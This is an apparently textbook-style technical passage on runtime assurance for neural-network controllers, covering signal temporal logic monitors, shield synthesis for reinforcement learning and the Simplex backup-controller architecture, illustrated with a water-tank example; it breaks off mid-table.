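Deshmukh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulation of a diesel engine's air system that takes 5 seconds to compute each simulated second. For one limit on overshoot, the monitor could stop 801 of 1,000 runs early, which cut the total time from 33.4 hours to 26.2. With settings that never allowed an early stop, it added less than 0.2% to the running time. In a second study, on student programs for a simulated robot, they reported an overhead below 1%, but their timings for two of the nine requirements imply about 2% and 10%. The time savings apply only to testing, because a real flight has to continue after the monitor reaches a verdict.

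RTAMT is aimed more directly at running systems. It connects to the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework for robots, and to the modelling environment Simulink. On a desktop computer, Yamaguchi and colleagues measured about half a millisecond per reading for the slowest variant, which is written in Python. The C++ version was roughly ten times as fast. Either would fit easily into the tank's 2-second cycle.

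RTAMT rewrites formulas that refer to the future so that they refer to the past. "If there is a request, a grant follows within 5 seconds" becomes "if there was a request exactly 5 seconds ago, there has been a grant since". The new formula is exact but delays the verdict to the end of the longest time window. If an engineer writes one formula requiring both that the level is at most 10 now and that some response arrives within 8 seconds, the rewritten version checks the level from 8 seconds ago, so a warning about the level can come 8 seconds late. Separate monitors for the two requirements avoid this delay in checking the level.

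### The verdict on the tank

At 4 seconds the tank's level is 9 and its robustness is +1. If the network then outputs a flow of +1, the monitor raises no alarm, because the formula depends only on the level. By the next reading the tank has overflowed, with a level of 11 and a robustness of −1.

With a real gauge, the monitor might never report the overflow. A full tank holds 10 litres however much water spills over the side, so the gauge would read 10 and the robustness would not fall below 0. Deshmukh and colleagues count 0 as satisfying a formula and Koll and colleagues call it inconclusive, so neither convention would give a violation. To detect the overflow, the engineer would need a limit slightly below the brim or a sensor outside the tank.

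These numbers illustrate Mitsch and Platzer's objection that checking the requirement, or even the invariant, comes too late. A robustness of +1 measures a distance in litres, not how fast the water is rising. At level 9 the robustness is the same whether the network proposes the safe flow of +0.5 or the dangerous flow of +1, and no condition on the level alone can distinguish the two. A condition that accepts level 9 lets the dangerous flow through, and one that rejects level 9 raises an alarm in a state from which the tank is easy to control. The controller monitor avoids this because its condition includes the proposed flow.

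### Stricter formulas and earlier signals

The simplest remedy is a margin. If the formula requires x ≤ 8, the first reading above 8 can be at most 10, because no more than 2 litres can flow in between readings. A fallback that closes the inlet at that reading still prevents an overflow. The margin makes the monitor less permissive, as the ban on inflow above 8 litres does, and the engineer needs a model of the plant to choose it. An STL formula can also include the proposed flow as a signal, so the proof-derived condition f ≤ (10 − x)/2 can itself be written in STL.

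Another remedy is to monitor something that goes wrong before the outcome does. Yamaguchi and colleagues did this with a simulation of Toyota's Human Support Robot. One formula required the robot to keep its distance from obstacles, and others covered the software that recognises objects, plans the path and follows it. The planner's formula required the planned path to stay clear of obstacles. When the researchers deliberately gave the robot faulty waypoints, the planned path violated this formula before the robot hit a desk. This approach suits a neural network that plans a path some seconds ahead. A network that directly sets a valve or a steering angle produces no plan to check, so the monitor needs a model to predict what will happen.

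### Can the formula still be satisfied?

The interval of Deshmukh and colleagues allows the future signal to take any value in its range, including values that the physics rules out. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, narrow the possible futures with an equation, assumed exact, that gives the next state from the current state and the control input. Before the system starts, a program computes the feasible states for each time step, working backwards from the last step the formula covers. For an "always" formula, a state is feasible at the last step if the formula permits it. At earlier steps, some control input must also lead from that state to a feasible state at the next step. While the system runs, the monitor only looks up whether the measured state is in the feasible set for the current step.

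Yu and colleagues give an example of a system with a single state variable x between 0 and 5 and an input u between −1 and 1. The next state is 0.2x² + 0.16x + u. Among other things, the formula requires x to lie between 0 and 1 from step 12 to step 15. Even with the lowest input, −1, x can reach that range from step 11 only if 0.2x² + 0.16x − 1 is at most 1, which means x must be no more than about 2.79. In the run they show, the state at step 11 is outside the feasible set, and the monitor raises an alarm before the target window opens. A monitor without a model would still be undecided, because without the dynamics it cannot rule out x dropping to any value at the next step.

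Their method handles only formulas in which no time operator contains another. *Model Predictive Online Monitoring of Dynamical Systems for Nested Signal Temporal Logic* (Han, Li and Yin, 2025) removes this restriction. A nested formula may have several deadlines running at once, so the monitor records whether each basic condition held, failed or is still open at each time step. The new method computes a separate feasible set for every record that leaves the formula undecided. In one example, a heated room must return to between 20 and 25 degrees within 5 minutes of every moment in a 10-minute period. Two temperature curves are identical until step 13, when the monitor flags one of them because no setting of the heater valve could still bring the room back in time. In another example, a robot has to visit two regions within 6 seconds and stay in the second for 2 seconds. The monitor flags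 one run at the start, because the robot is too far away, and another at step 4.

Han and colleagues prove that their monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations if the model and the computed feasible sets are exact. For nonlinear systems, the program usually has to approximate these sets. If the approximate set is too large, the monitor can miss a violation, and if it is too small, the monitor raises false alarms. Yu and colleagues recommend the smaller set for safety-critical systems. They also note that computing each set takes exponentially more work as the number of state variables grows, although all of this work happens offline.

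An exact monitor of this kind raises an alarm only when no control input can still satisfy the formula. The warning comes before the violation but too late to prevent it, though it may leave time to limit the damage. If a car is speeding towards a wall, for example, the alarm comes once the brakes can no longer stop it in time. To warn early enough for prevention, a monitor must use a smaller set of states or test where the proposed action leads.

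The method doesn't help on the tank. The controller can still choose a flow of zero or less at every level up to 10, so the feasible set is the same as the requirement, and level 9 passes. The monitor tests whether some flow keeps the tank safe, but vetting a network requires knowing whether the flow it proposes does. The set becomes useful if the monitor looks up the predicted next state instead of the current one. A flow of +1 for 2 seconds raises the level from 9 to 11, which is outside the set, so the monitor can reject the action before any water moves.

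### Forecasts with a bounded chance of error

If no reliable equation exists, a monitor can use a forecast. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, append a prediction to the recorded signal and compute the robustness of the combined signal. They describe a drone that must reach 600 feet within 5 minutes of take-off. If it is 100 feet short with a minute to go, whether it can still reach 600 feet in time depends on how fast it can climb. The climb rate varies with the weather and the load, so a value fixed in advance would have to be the worst case. A forecast can account for current conditions, but the resulting robustness is only as good as the forecast.

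Han and colleagues note that recent predictive monitors often forecast with neural networks trained on past data, and that these forecasts may be unreliable. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches an error bound to any forecaster, including a neural network, without examining how the forecaster works. Lars Lindemann, Deshmukh and co-workers applied it to STL monitoring in 2023.

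For the tank, an engineer might record 99 runs with the neural controller that were not used to train the forecaster. For each run, the engineer notes how far the actual level exceeded the forecast at the same fixed point, then sorts the 99 errors by size. Suppose the 95th smallest is 0.3 litres. If the next run is of the same kind as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it exceeds the 95th smallest with a probability of at most 5%. In the new run, the monitor adds 0.3 to the forecast before it computes the robustness. A forecast of 9.6 becomes 9.9, so the robustness is +0.1 and the monitor raises no alarm. A forecast of 9.8 becomes 10.1, so the robustness is −0.1 and the monitor raises an alarm while the level is still below the brim.

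A formula that covers many time steps needs a bound that holds for all the forecasts together. The engineer can divide the 5% among the steps, which widens each margin, or apply the ranking to the error in the whole formula's forecast robustness, which requires only one margin.

The bound holds even for a poor forecaster, but larger forecast errors widen the margin until the monitor raises alarms in harmless situations. Han and colleagues likewise say that these methods can make a monitor more conservative. The 5% is an average over runs, so the error rate in a rare, dangerous state may be much higher. Above all, the bound holds only if the new run resembles the calibration runs. Retraining the network changes how the tank behaves, and so does a fallback that starts to intervene, so after either change the engineer has to record new runs and recalculate the margin.

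## How does an automata-based shield decide which actions to allow?

Yu and colleagues compute in advance the states from which a controller can still meet its requirement, and their monitor checks whether the current state is one of them. A shield uses a similar set of states but checks where each action could lead, so it can reject an action before the plant moves. Alshiekh and colleagues compute the set from two finite automata, one for the requirement and one for the plant. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states that moves from one state to another at each step.

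### From a rule to an automaton

The requirement starts as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL resembles STL, but time advances in numbered steps and the basic statements are simply true or false. G and F again mean "always" and "eventually", now without a time window, and X means "at the next step". Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank whose inlet valve wears out if it switches too often. Once opened, it must stay open for at least three steps of one second each:

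G((closed ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))

Whenever the valve opens, it must stay open for at least three steps. The sequence closed, open, open, closed breaks this rule at its fourth step, and no later step can repair it. A formula is a safety formula if every violation shows up in this way after finitely many steps. "The valve eventually opens" is not a safety formula, because however long the valve has stayed closed, it might still open later.

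Standard algorithms translate an LTL safety formula into an automaton. The valve rule needs four ordinary states and an error state:

| Current state | Next state if the valve is open | Next state if the valve is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open 1 | Closed |
| Open 1 (open for one step) | Open 2 | Error |
| Open 2 (open for two steps) | Open 3 | Error |
| Open 3 (open for three steps or more) | Open 3 | Closed |

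The current state records everything about the past that matters for the rule. The hot-water tank has a matching rule for closing the valve, so its automaton must also count closed steps, for a total of six ordinary states.

### A finite model of the plant

This automaton detects a violation only when it happens. To look ahead, the shield needs a second automaton, the abstraction, which describes how the plant may respond to each action. The hot-water tank holds 100 litres. Its valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second when open, and users draw off 0 to 1 litre a second. In one step, the level therefore rises by 0 to 2 litres with the valve open and falls by 0 to 1 litre with it closed.

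The abstraction must allow everything the real tank can do, and it may allow more. It can leave out anything that does not affect safety. In this example, it leaves out the heater, even though the learning program has to find out how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which nobody knows in advance.

### The safety game

An algorithm now pairs every state of the first automaton with every state of the second. Each pair, such as "Open 2, 98 litres", is a position in a game. The controller chooses a valve setting, and the environment chooses any change of level that the abstraction allows. The controller loses if it breaks the valve rule or the tank runs empty or full. A controller that can win against the worst possible environment is safe however users draw hot water.

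The game for the hot-water tank has 602 states, which matches six valve states times 100 water levels, plus two special states. One special state is the error state, and the other covers every case in which the plant does something the abstraction rules out. The game counts that second state as a win for the controller, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds once the plant departs from its model.

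The winning region is the set of positions from which the controller can keep from ever losing. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to compute it. The method starts with the set S of all safe positions and removes from S every position that has no action whose possible outcomes all lie in S. Removing positions may leave others without such an action, so the method repeats this step until S reaches a fixed point, meaning that it no longer changes. The process has to stop because the game is finite and every round before the last removes at least one position.

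A few positions of the hot-water tank show how the danger spreads backwards:

1. In "Open 2, 98 litres" the valve must stay open for another step, and the level may reach 100. The algorithm removes this position in the first round.
2. In "Open 1, 96 litres" the valve must also stay open, which may lead to "Open 2, 98 litres". That position has gone, so the algorithm removes this one too.
3. In "Closed, 94 litres" opening the valve may lead to "Open 1, 96 litres". Keeping it closed is still fine, so the position stays in the winning region, but opening the valve there is now unsafe.

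The shield allows an action if and only if every possible outcome lies in the winning region. For this tank, it blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds, letting in up to 2 litres a second. It keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it means three seconds without inflow, during which users may draw off 3 litres. The synthesis algorithm computes both limits automatically.

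The winning region is an invariant in the same sense as in the dL proofs. In dL, a person has to find the invariant and a prover checks it. The algorithm that computes the winning region finds the largest invariant automatically, but only for a finite model.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. If it blocks an action, then in the game the environment can force a violation after that action, using only behaviour that the abstraction allows. This means that in some plant consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, the action would carry a real chance of an unavoidable violation. A shield built only from the abstraction could not rule that plant out. The action might still be harmless in the real plant, so the result is only as strong as the abstraction is precise.

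### Before the learner or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield in one of two positions. A preemptive shield comes before the learning program and hands it the list of safe actions at every step, from which the program picks one. A post-posed shield comes after the program, lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. (Corsi and colleagues use the similar terms pre-shielding and post-shielding differently, for shields used during training and during deployment.)

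With a preemptive shield, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem without the unsafe actions. Any algorithm guaranteed to converge on ordinary problems therefore still converges, provided its input includes the shield's state as well as the plant's. Without the shield's state, nothing in the input would explain why the valve may close at one moment but not at another when the water level is the same. For a simple rule such as "the level never exceeds 10", the shield often needs no memory, so the learner needs no extra input.

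When a network outputs a score for each action, the agent can take the highest-scoring one on the list of allowed actions. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplies this list as a mask of yes-or-no values at every training step.

A post-posed shield suits a network that has already been trained, since the network need not know about the shield. If the shield replaces actions during training, the designer has to decide whether to penalize the learner for the action it proposed or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Neither choice ensures that the trained network avoids unsafe actions, so Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to stay in place after training. The learner may also submit several actions in order of preference, and the shield then picks the first safe one.

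### The verdict on the 10-litre tank

For the tank used throughout, suppose the controller chooses a flow of −1, 0 or +1 and holds it for 2 seconds. The level is continuous, so the abstraction divides it into one-litre cells: [0,1), which contains 0 but not 1, [1,2), and so on up to [9,10). The shield treats levels of 10 litres or more as overflow. Its only information about the level is the cell, so it has to treat all levels in a cell alike.

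A flow of +1 raises the level by 2 litres, which takes [7,8) to [9,10) and [8,9) into the overflow cell. A flow of 0 leaves every cell where it is, so the algorithm removes nothing and all ten cells belong to the winning region. A flow of −1 is always allowed if overflow is the only danger. The finished shield fits in a table:

| Level | Flows the shield allows |
|---|---|
| From 0 to just under 8 | −1, 0, +1 |
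| From 8 to just under 10 | −1, 0 |

The table stays the same if the next control cycle may come early, because a shorter inflow cannot take the water any higher.

At level 9 the shield blocks +1, as the ModelPlex controller monitor does. It also blocks +1 at exactly 8, although that flow would bring the tank to 10 litres, which is within bounds. It does so because the cell [8,9) also contains 8.5, from which the same flow would overflow the tank.

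Here the grid makes the shield block +1 unnecessarily at only a single level, because the true limit lies on the edge of a cell. With a control cycle of 1.5 seconds, +1 would be safe up to level 8.5, but the shield would still block it throughout [8,9) and lose half a litre of usable range. The grid can also rule out small flows that are safe. The controller monitor accepts +0.2 at level 9, but a shield with +0.2 on its list would have to refuse it there, because that flow adds 0.4 litres and would take some levels in [9,10) past 10. With half-litre cells the shield could accept it, since no level in [9,9.5) would rise above 9.9.

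Corsi and colleagues note that a shield computed on a grid is safe for the real plant but is as permissive as possible only for the abstraction. A finer grid makes the shield more permissive but increases the time needed to compute it.

### The first experiments with learners

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on small problems, and the synthesis took seconds on a desktop computer:

| Task | What the shield enforces | Synthesis time |
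|---|---|---|
| Robot on a 9 × 9 grid with four bombs | No crashes, and no more than two consecutive steps on a bomb | 2 s |
| Robot on a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent | No crashes | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | No crashes into walls | 2 s |
| Hot-water tank | Level limits and valve timing | Under 1 s |

In the grid worlds, only the unshielded learners received negative rewards. The shielded learners also tended to learn faster, partly because a learner that submits three ranked actions can update its estimates for up to four actions in a single step. On the larger grid, only a learner that submitted three actions and received no penalties for corrections found the best route. The others learned a longer one.

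A neural network with three hidden layers chose the car's heading from eight options. The car moved 3 pixels per step in a 480 by 480 pixel square. Its shield received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. This supports the claim that a coarse abstraction can be enough.

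In the Atari game Seaquest, a network learned to steer a submarine from the screen image alone. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, and kept it from surfacing without divers while it still had enough oxygen. The submarine never broke either rule, and the network scored about the same with the shield as without it. The shield read the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers directly from the game simulator, whereas a real vehicle would need sensors that measure such quantities reliably.

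### Chance instead of the worst case

A shield that assumes worst-case behavior from other robots may have no actions to allow. If another robot could block every corridor, for example, no route is safe against it, and the winning region may be empty. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) credit Jansen and co-workers with an alternative, the probabilistic shield. Its model assigns a probability to each move of the other robots, and some shields re-estimate these probabilities during operation. For each state and action, an algorithm computes the chance of a violation within the next k steps, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible after that action.

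The shield then compares each action with the safest one available. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, allow an action if

δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If the safest action carries a risk of 2% and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. With δ = 1 it allows only the safest action. At least one action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck for lack of a permitted move. But the shield would also let through a risk of 60% if nothing better were available, and by then it is too late to object. Conversely, if some action carries no risk at all, every risky action fails the test, however small δ is (unless it is zero).

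The horizon is limited to k steps because, over an unlimited time, the probability of a violation is often 1 for every action, which would make comparing them useless. However, a short horizon may lead the agent into a state where every option is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues recommend looking further ahead than the distance between two neighbouring decision points.

A shield can also use a fixed limit on risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses limits of 0.01 and 0.001 for an agent that may slip on its way past lava. The shields kept the agent at a distance from the lava with few violations, while an unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attaches safety information to each state and restricts the agent's actions in this enlarged model. It proves that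 the best policy inside its shield is also the best of all safe policies. The proof covers finite models whose safety-relevant behaviour is known.

### Computing the shield on the way

The probabilistic shield of Jansen and co-workers took about 6 hours to compute for a horizon of 10 steps, because the algorithm analyses every action in every state. Most of those states never occur in practice, so Könighofer and colleagues analyse only the states the system can soon reach, while it runs. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has no choice to make until the next junction, and the shield uses that time to work out the risk of each possible turn.

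They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake, in which the shield must keep its snake from colliding with the other snake or with itself. Across 200 measurements per setting, a horizon of up to 17 steps always took less than a second. A horizon of 20 steps took less than a second on average and about 3 seconds at worst. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and the average exceeds 10 seconds close to 30 steps. The length of the snakes made little difference, even though the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with it.

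With a horizon of 15, a simple learner and its shield won 96 of 100 games, while the same learner trained without a shield won 54. In another experiment, on a neural network trained to cut off its opponent, removing the shield after training hurt performance. In 1,000 games played without a shield, the network trained behind one won 698, and the network trained without one won 870. The likely reason is that a learner whose shield always intervenes gets little experience of what happens without intervention. Penalizing blocked actions during training raised the 698 wins to 776 at best. With a shield during play, all the networks won between 906 and 925 games.

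Online shielding has no upper limit on its computing time, so it only suits systems that can wait for a late answer. Könighofer and colleagues expect it to fail when every state requires a decision, because there is almost no time between decisions and the number of possible futures grows very quickly. A network that sets a valve or a steering angle many times a second has this problem.

### Rules about numbers

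The shields so far work with true-or-false statements, so somebody has to choose the cells into which a continuous quantity falls. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, let formulas contain comparisons between numbers and have an algorithm derive the cells. In their example the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the controller answers with an integer y, under two rules:

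- If x is below 10, then y must be above 9 at the next step.
- If x is 10 or more, then y must be at most x.

The infinitely many values of x fall into three groups, according to which conditions y can meet. If x is 10 or more, y can be both greater than 9 and at most x. If x is 8 or less, y can be both greater than x and at most 9. If x is exactly 9, neither combination is possible. The algorithm replaces the numbers with these groups and passes the resulting Boolean formula to an ordinary synthesis tool.

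Suppose the environment produces the inputs x = 15, 15, 7, 5, 10 and the network outputs y = 6, 5, 13, 16, 11. The shield allows the first four outputs. At the fifth step, y must be above 9 because the previous x was 5, and at most 10 because x is now 10. The only integer that meets both conditions is 10, so the shield replaces 11 with 10. When several corrections are possible, the shield can choose the one closest to the network's output.

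Rodríguez and colleagues measured the run time of their shields on 13 specifications from earlier work. Computing the numerical output took 0.157 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.557 milliseconds for the earlier method. Their shields built from the winning region interfere less, while those built from a single winning strategy are faster to compute but may overrule a harmless action only because it differs from the strategy's choice.

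A formula in this logic can compare only values from the same step. It can state that the flow must not exceed (10 − x)/2, and the shield would then replace a flow of +1 at level 9 with +0.5, without the losses that a grid causes. But the formula cannot directly state that the next level equals the current one plus twice the flow, so the limit on the tank's flow has to come from somewhere else, such as a proof in dL.

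### Requirements that change

Ordinary synthesis produces a shield for one fixed requirement, but when a robot discovers obstacles only as they come into view, the requirement changes at almost every step. Preparing a shield for every possible arrangement of obstacles is infeasible. Corsi and colleagues, for example, divide the robot's field of view into a 20 by 20 grid of cells, any of which may contain an obstacle, so there are 2⁴⁰⁰ arrangements.

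Their dynamic shield requires synthesizing only 400 shields in advance, one for each cell. At run time, it combines the shields for the occupied cells by keeping only the actions that all of them allow. This can leave a state with no action, for example when the shield for one obstacle allows only a left turn and the shield for another allows only a right turn. The algorithm removes such states, along with every action that could lead into them. This may leave other states without an action, so it repeats the removal until every remaining state has one. This is the same fixed-point computation as before, but it is faster because it starts from far fewer transitions.

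Because obstacles may also lie just out of sight, the shield treats everything beyond the field of view as occupied. If the new view leaves no safe action, the robot keeps using the previous shield, which remains valid as long as the obstacles do not move. Corsi and colleagues prove that the robot then always has a safe action. In simulation it sometimes got stuck, which they call a known issue in shielding.

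The robot is a simplified vehicle with a position, a heading and small random disturbances, which makes it one of the more realistic tests of a shield on a continuous plant. Updating the shield during operation took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on a personal computer, up to five times faster than computing a new shield from scratch. But the vehicle model advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so these updates would be too slow for a vehicle that has to act at every step.

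### How the cost grows

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At ten cells per variable, the tank needs 10 cells, a system with three variables needs 1,000, and a quadrotor with 12 variables would need a trillion. Rules that involve memory multiply the count by the number of automaton states, so adding the four-state valve automaton would turn the tank's 10 cells into 40 positions.

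Corsi and colleagues report times for three grid sizes. The numbers of cells below follow from the side lengths of their cells and leave out the border around the field of view:

| Cell size (position, position, heading) | Cells, roughly | Time to build the abstraction | Time to compute the shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 8,400 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 16,000 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
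| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 35,000 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

Making the cells about 40% narrower quadruples their number and raises the total time from about 3 minutes to 19. This is acceptable for three variables, since the computation runs only once, before the robot starts. Each additional variable would multiply the work.

Researchers have tried several ways to avoid this growth. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into smaller ones, computes their shields in parallel and passes information between them. Other methods first verify the network and shield it only where verification fails.

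*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) describes a shield for continuous states that learns as it goes. It starts from a small set of states with known safe actions, then alternates between enlarging the set and certifying the result. The shield still uses a grid, rounding each state to a lattice point. Its basic guarantee is weaker than that of a safety game because an allowed action keeps the system inside the set only with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. With ε = 0.001, the probability of leaving the set at some point in 1,000 steps could be as high as about 63%.

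## How does Simplex decide when a backup controller takes over?

The Simplex architecture pairs the neural controller with a backup controller that engineers already trust, whereas a shield uses a table of safe actions. In every control cycle, a small program chooses which controller steers the plant. It must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the plant safe, so most of the design work goes into deciding when to switch.

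### Two controllers and a decision module

Simplex pairs an advanced controller that performs well but is unverified, here the neural network, with a simple, verified baseline controller that usually performs worse. The decision module sends the advanced controller's actions to the plant until one of them would lead to a state that the baseline controller might not be able to handle, then switches to the baseline.

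Sha explains the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting example. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct but not a fast, complicated one. A small verified component lets the fast program reorder the items in a list but not change them, then checks in one pass whether the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

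Control commands are harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether a steering command, for example, is the right one. Sha instead treats a command as safe to execute if it leads to a state from which the simple controller can still stabilise the plant. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777, the normal flight controller is new and complex, while the secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the older laws can manage.

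In an early demonstration by Sha and colleagues, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole hinged to a moving cart. Audience members rewrote the control program while it was running and could insert any bug, but their changes could improve the control but not degrade it. In *The Simplex architecture for safe online control system upgrades* (1998), Seto, Krogh and colleagues applied the architecture to a plasma process that deposits thin films.

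The trusted part must also be protected from interference by the neural network. For example, a neural network program stuck in an endless loop could use up the processor time that the baseline controller needs. In the 1995 design, all communication with the outside goes through the trusted unit, and the operating system can give that unit a higher priority than the untrusted programs.

### Finding the recoverable region

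*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable region as the largest set of safe states that the plant never leaves while the baseline controller acts. The region is therefore an invariant, like a shield's winning region, but it includes only the states from which the baseline controller keeps the plant safe, while the winning region includes every state from which some controller could.

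For the car approaching a wall, the condition v² ≤ 2d assumes full braking. If the baseline controller uses only half the braking force, perhaps for passenger comfort, the condition becomes v² ≤ d. At 50 metres from the wall, the decision module would have to switch at about 7 metres per second instead of 10.

**Lyapunov functions.** A Lyapunov function gives every state a number, much like an energy, that falls as the baseline controller brings the plant to rest. The states whose number is at most some value c form a region that the plant cannot leave, because leaving would require the number to rise. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a mass with position x and velocity v, both of which must stay between −1 and 1. The baseline controller accelerates the mass by −x − v, assuming that its actuator is strong enough. A suitable function is

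V = 1.2x² + 0.2xv + 1.1v²

Under this controller, V changes at the rate −0.2x² − 2v², so it never increases. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that lies inside the square of permitted states and covers about 69% of it. Some states outside the ellipse are also recoverable, so a decision module that uses the ellipse will sometimes switch earlier than necessary.

For linear systems with linear limits, an optimiser can find the baseline controller and its ellipse together. The requirements become linear matrix inequalities, which are conditions on matrices whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, and standard solvers handle these efficiently. Phan and colleagues did this for an inverted pendulum with four state variables. The cart had to stay within 1 metre of the centre and below 1 metre per second, and the pole within 15 degrees of upright. The optimiser found a controller with four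 coefficients and a four-dimensional ellipsoid that lies within all the limits. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) points out that no comparably direct method exists for nonlinear systems.

A **barrier certificate** is a function h that is positive inside the recoverable region and zero on its edge, where the baseline controller must keep h from falling. The plant does not have to come to rest. For the car, h = 2d − v² works because the changes in 2d and v² cancel under full braking, so h stays constant. Yang, Islam and colleagues, in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, use such functions to find the recoverable region and the switching condition for hybrid systems. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with* (2026) builds barriers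 from Lyapunov functions. According to Hobbs and colleagues, software can find barrier certificates automatically when the equations of motion are polynomials, but this takes a moderate to large amount of computation.

Reachability analysis can also compute every state the plant may reach under the baseline controller and check that none is unsafe. When this is done entirely offline, it overestimates the reachable states, which shrinks the usable region. *Real-Time Reachability for Verified Simplex Design* (Bak, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) combines an offline analysis with a short reachability computation during operation. On a pendulum whose motor has limited strength, this made the usable region 227% larger than with the earlier approach.

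**Simulating the recovery.** The decision module can avoid storing a region by simulating the baseline's manoeuvre from the current state and checking that it ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at a standstill. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system does this by projecting the path of its roll and pull-up, and it takes over when that path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer. To decide how late the system could wait, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and start the recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that pilots would not regard a recovery as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Simulation copes well with complex systems, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

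### Switching forward on the tank

The decision module hands control to the baseline when the forward switching condition is true. Phan and colleagues require the condition to be true whenever the proposed action would take the plant out of the recoverable region by the next cycle. It may also be true at other times, which makes the system less permissive but no less safe.

Suppose the tank's baseline controller drains it at 1 litre a second. If overflow is the only danger, every level from 0 to 10 is recoverable, because draining cannot cause an overflow.

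Phan and colleagues describe one method that uses only the current state. It shrinks the recoverable region by the greatest change possible in one cycle, and switches to the backup controller as soon as the plant leaves the smaller region. On the tank, the network might choose +1 for the full 2 seconds, which adds 2 litres, so the decision module has to switch above 8 litres. The 1995 report by Sha and colleagues similarly divides states into operational, hazardous and mishap states. Tank levels up to 8 litres would be operational, levels between 8 and 10 hazardous, and an overflow a mishap.

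At level 9 this rule switches to the baseline even if the network proposes a flow of 0 or −1. The network can raise the level from 8 to 10 in one cycle, but it cannot hold the tank at 9, because the baseline starts draining as soon as the decision module reads that level. The network therefore cannot do a task that requires keeping the tank nearly full.

Another method simulates the proposed action for one cycle and checks the resulting state. At level 9 the decision module computes 9 + 2f and accepts the flow if the result is at most 10, so it refuses only flows above 0.5. The ModelPlex controller monitor has the same limit, so it could supply the decision module's test. If disturbances make the outcome uncertain, the module must compute all the states the plant could reach in one cycle and check that each is recoverable.

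### Switching back

In the original designs, the advanced controller stayed off until a person turned it on again. This works for a faulty software upgrade, which somebody has to repair anyway. But if a neural network makes one bad choice in an unusual state, the system loses the network's skill for the rest of the mission.

Returning control as soon as the danger has passed causes another problem. Suppose the tank's decision module uses the rule based on the level alone and the network always proposes +1. At level 9 the baseline takes over and drains the tank to 7. The module returns control, the network fills the tank to 9 and the baseline takes over again, so the valves reverse every 2 seconds. This repeated switching, called chatter, wears out equipment. If the baseline instead held the flow at 0, the level would stay at 9 and the network would never regain control.

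A reverse switching condition that requires more than the forward condition being false prevents both. If the draining baseline keeps control until the level falls to 4, the network can then fill at full speed for three cycles before the next switch. Phan and colleagues use such a margin for a small simulated rover, which counts as recoverable if it can brake to a stop at least 0.2 metres from any obstacle. With their numbers, the rover needs 0.41 metres of free space at full speed, and the network gets control back only when the rover has 0.81 metres.

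Their other method simulates the network's behaviour for several steps, 10 in their examples, and returns control to the network if no forward switch would occur in that time. The choice of method does not affect safety, provided that control never returns in a state where the forward condition holds.

### Retraining the network while the baseline is in control

If the network has not changed when it regains control, it may make the same mistake again. The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues therefore retrains the network while the baseline controller is in control. The network keeps proposing actions, and a simulation predicts the effect of each one. An action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region receives a large negative reward, and any other action receives a reward based on performance. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the network after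 every step.

The rover had to find its way past 12 obstacles to a target. Its network had already trained for 5 million steps. In 10,000 runs under Neural Simplex, the baseline took over in 456 and was in control for about 71,000 steps, each of which produced one update. Phan and colleagues then tested the network at several stages, without a baseline controller, from the same 1,000 starting positions:

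| Network | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that reached the target | Runs that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 100 | 865 | 35 |
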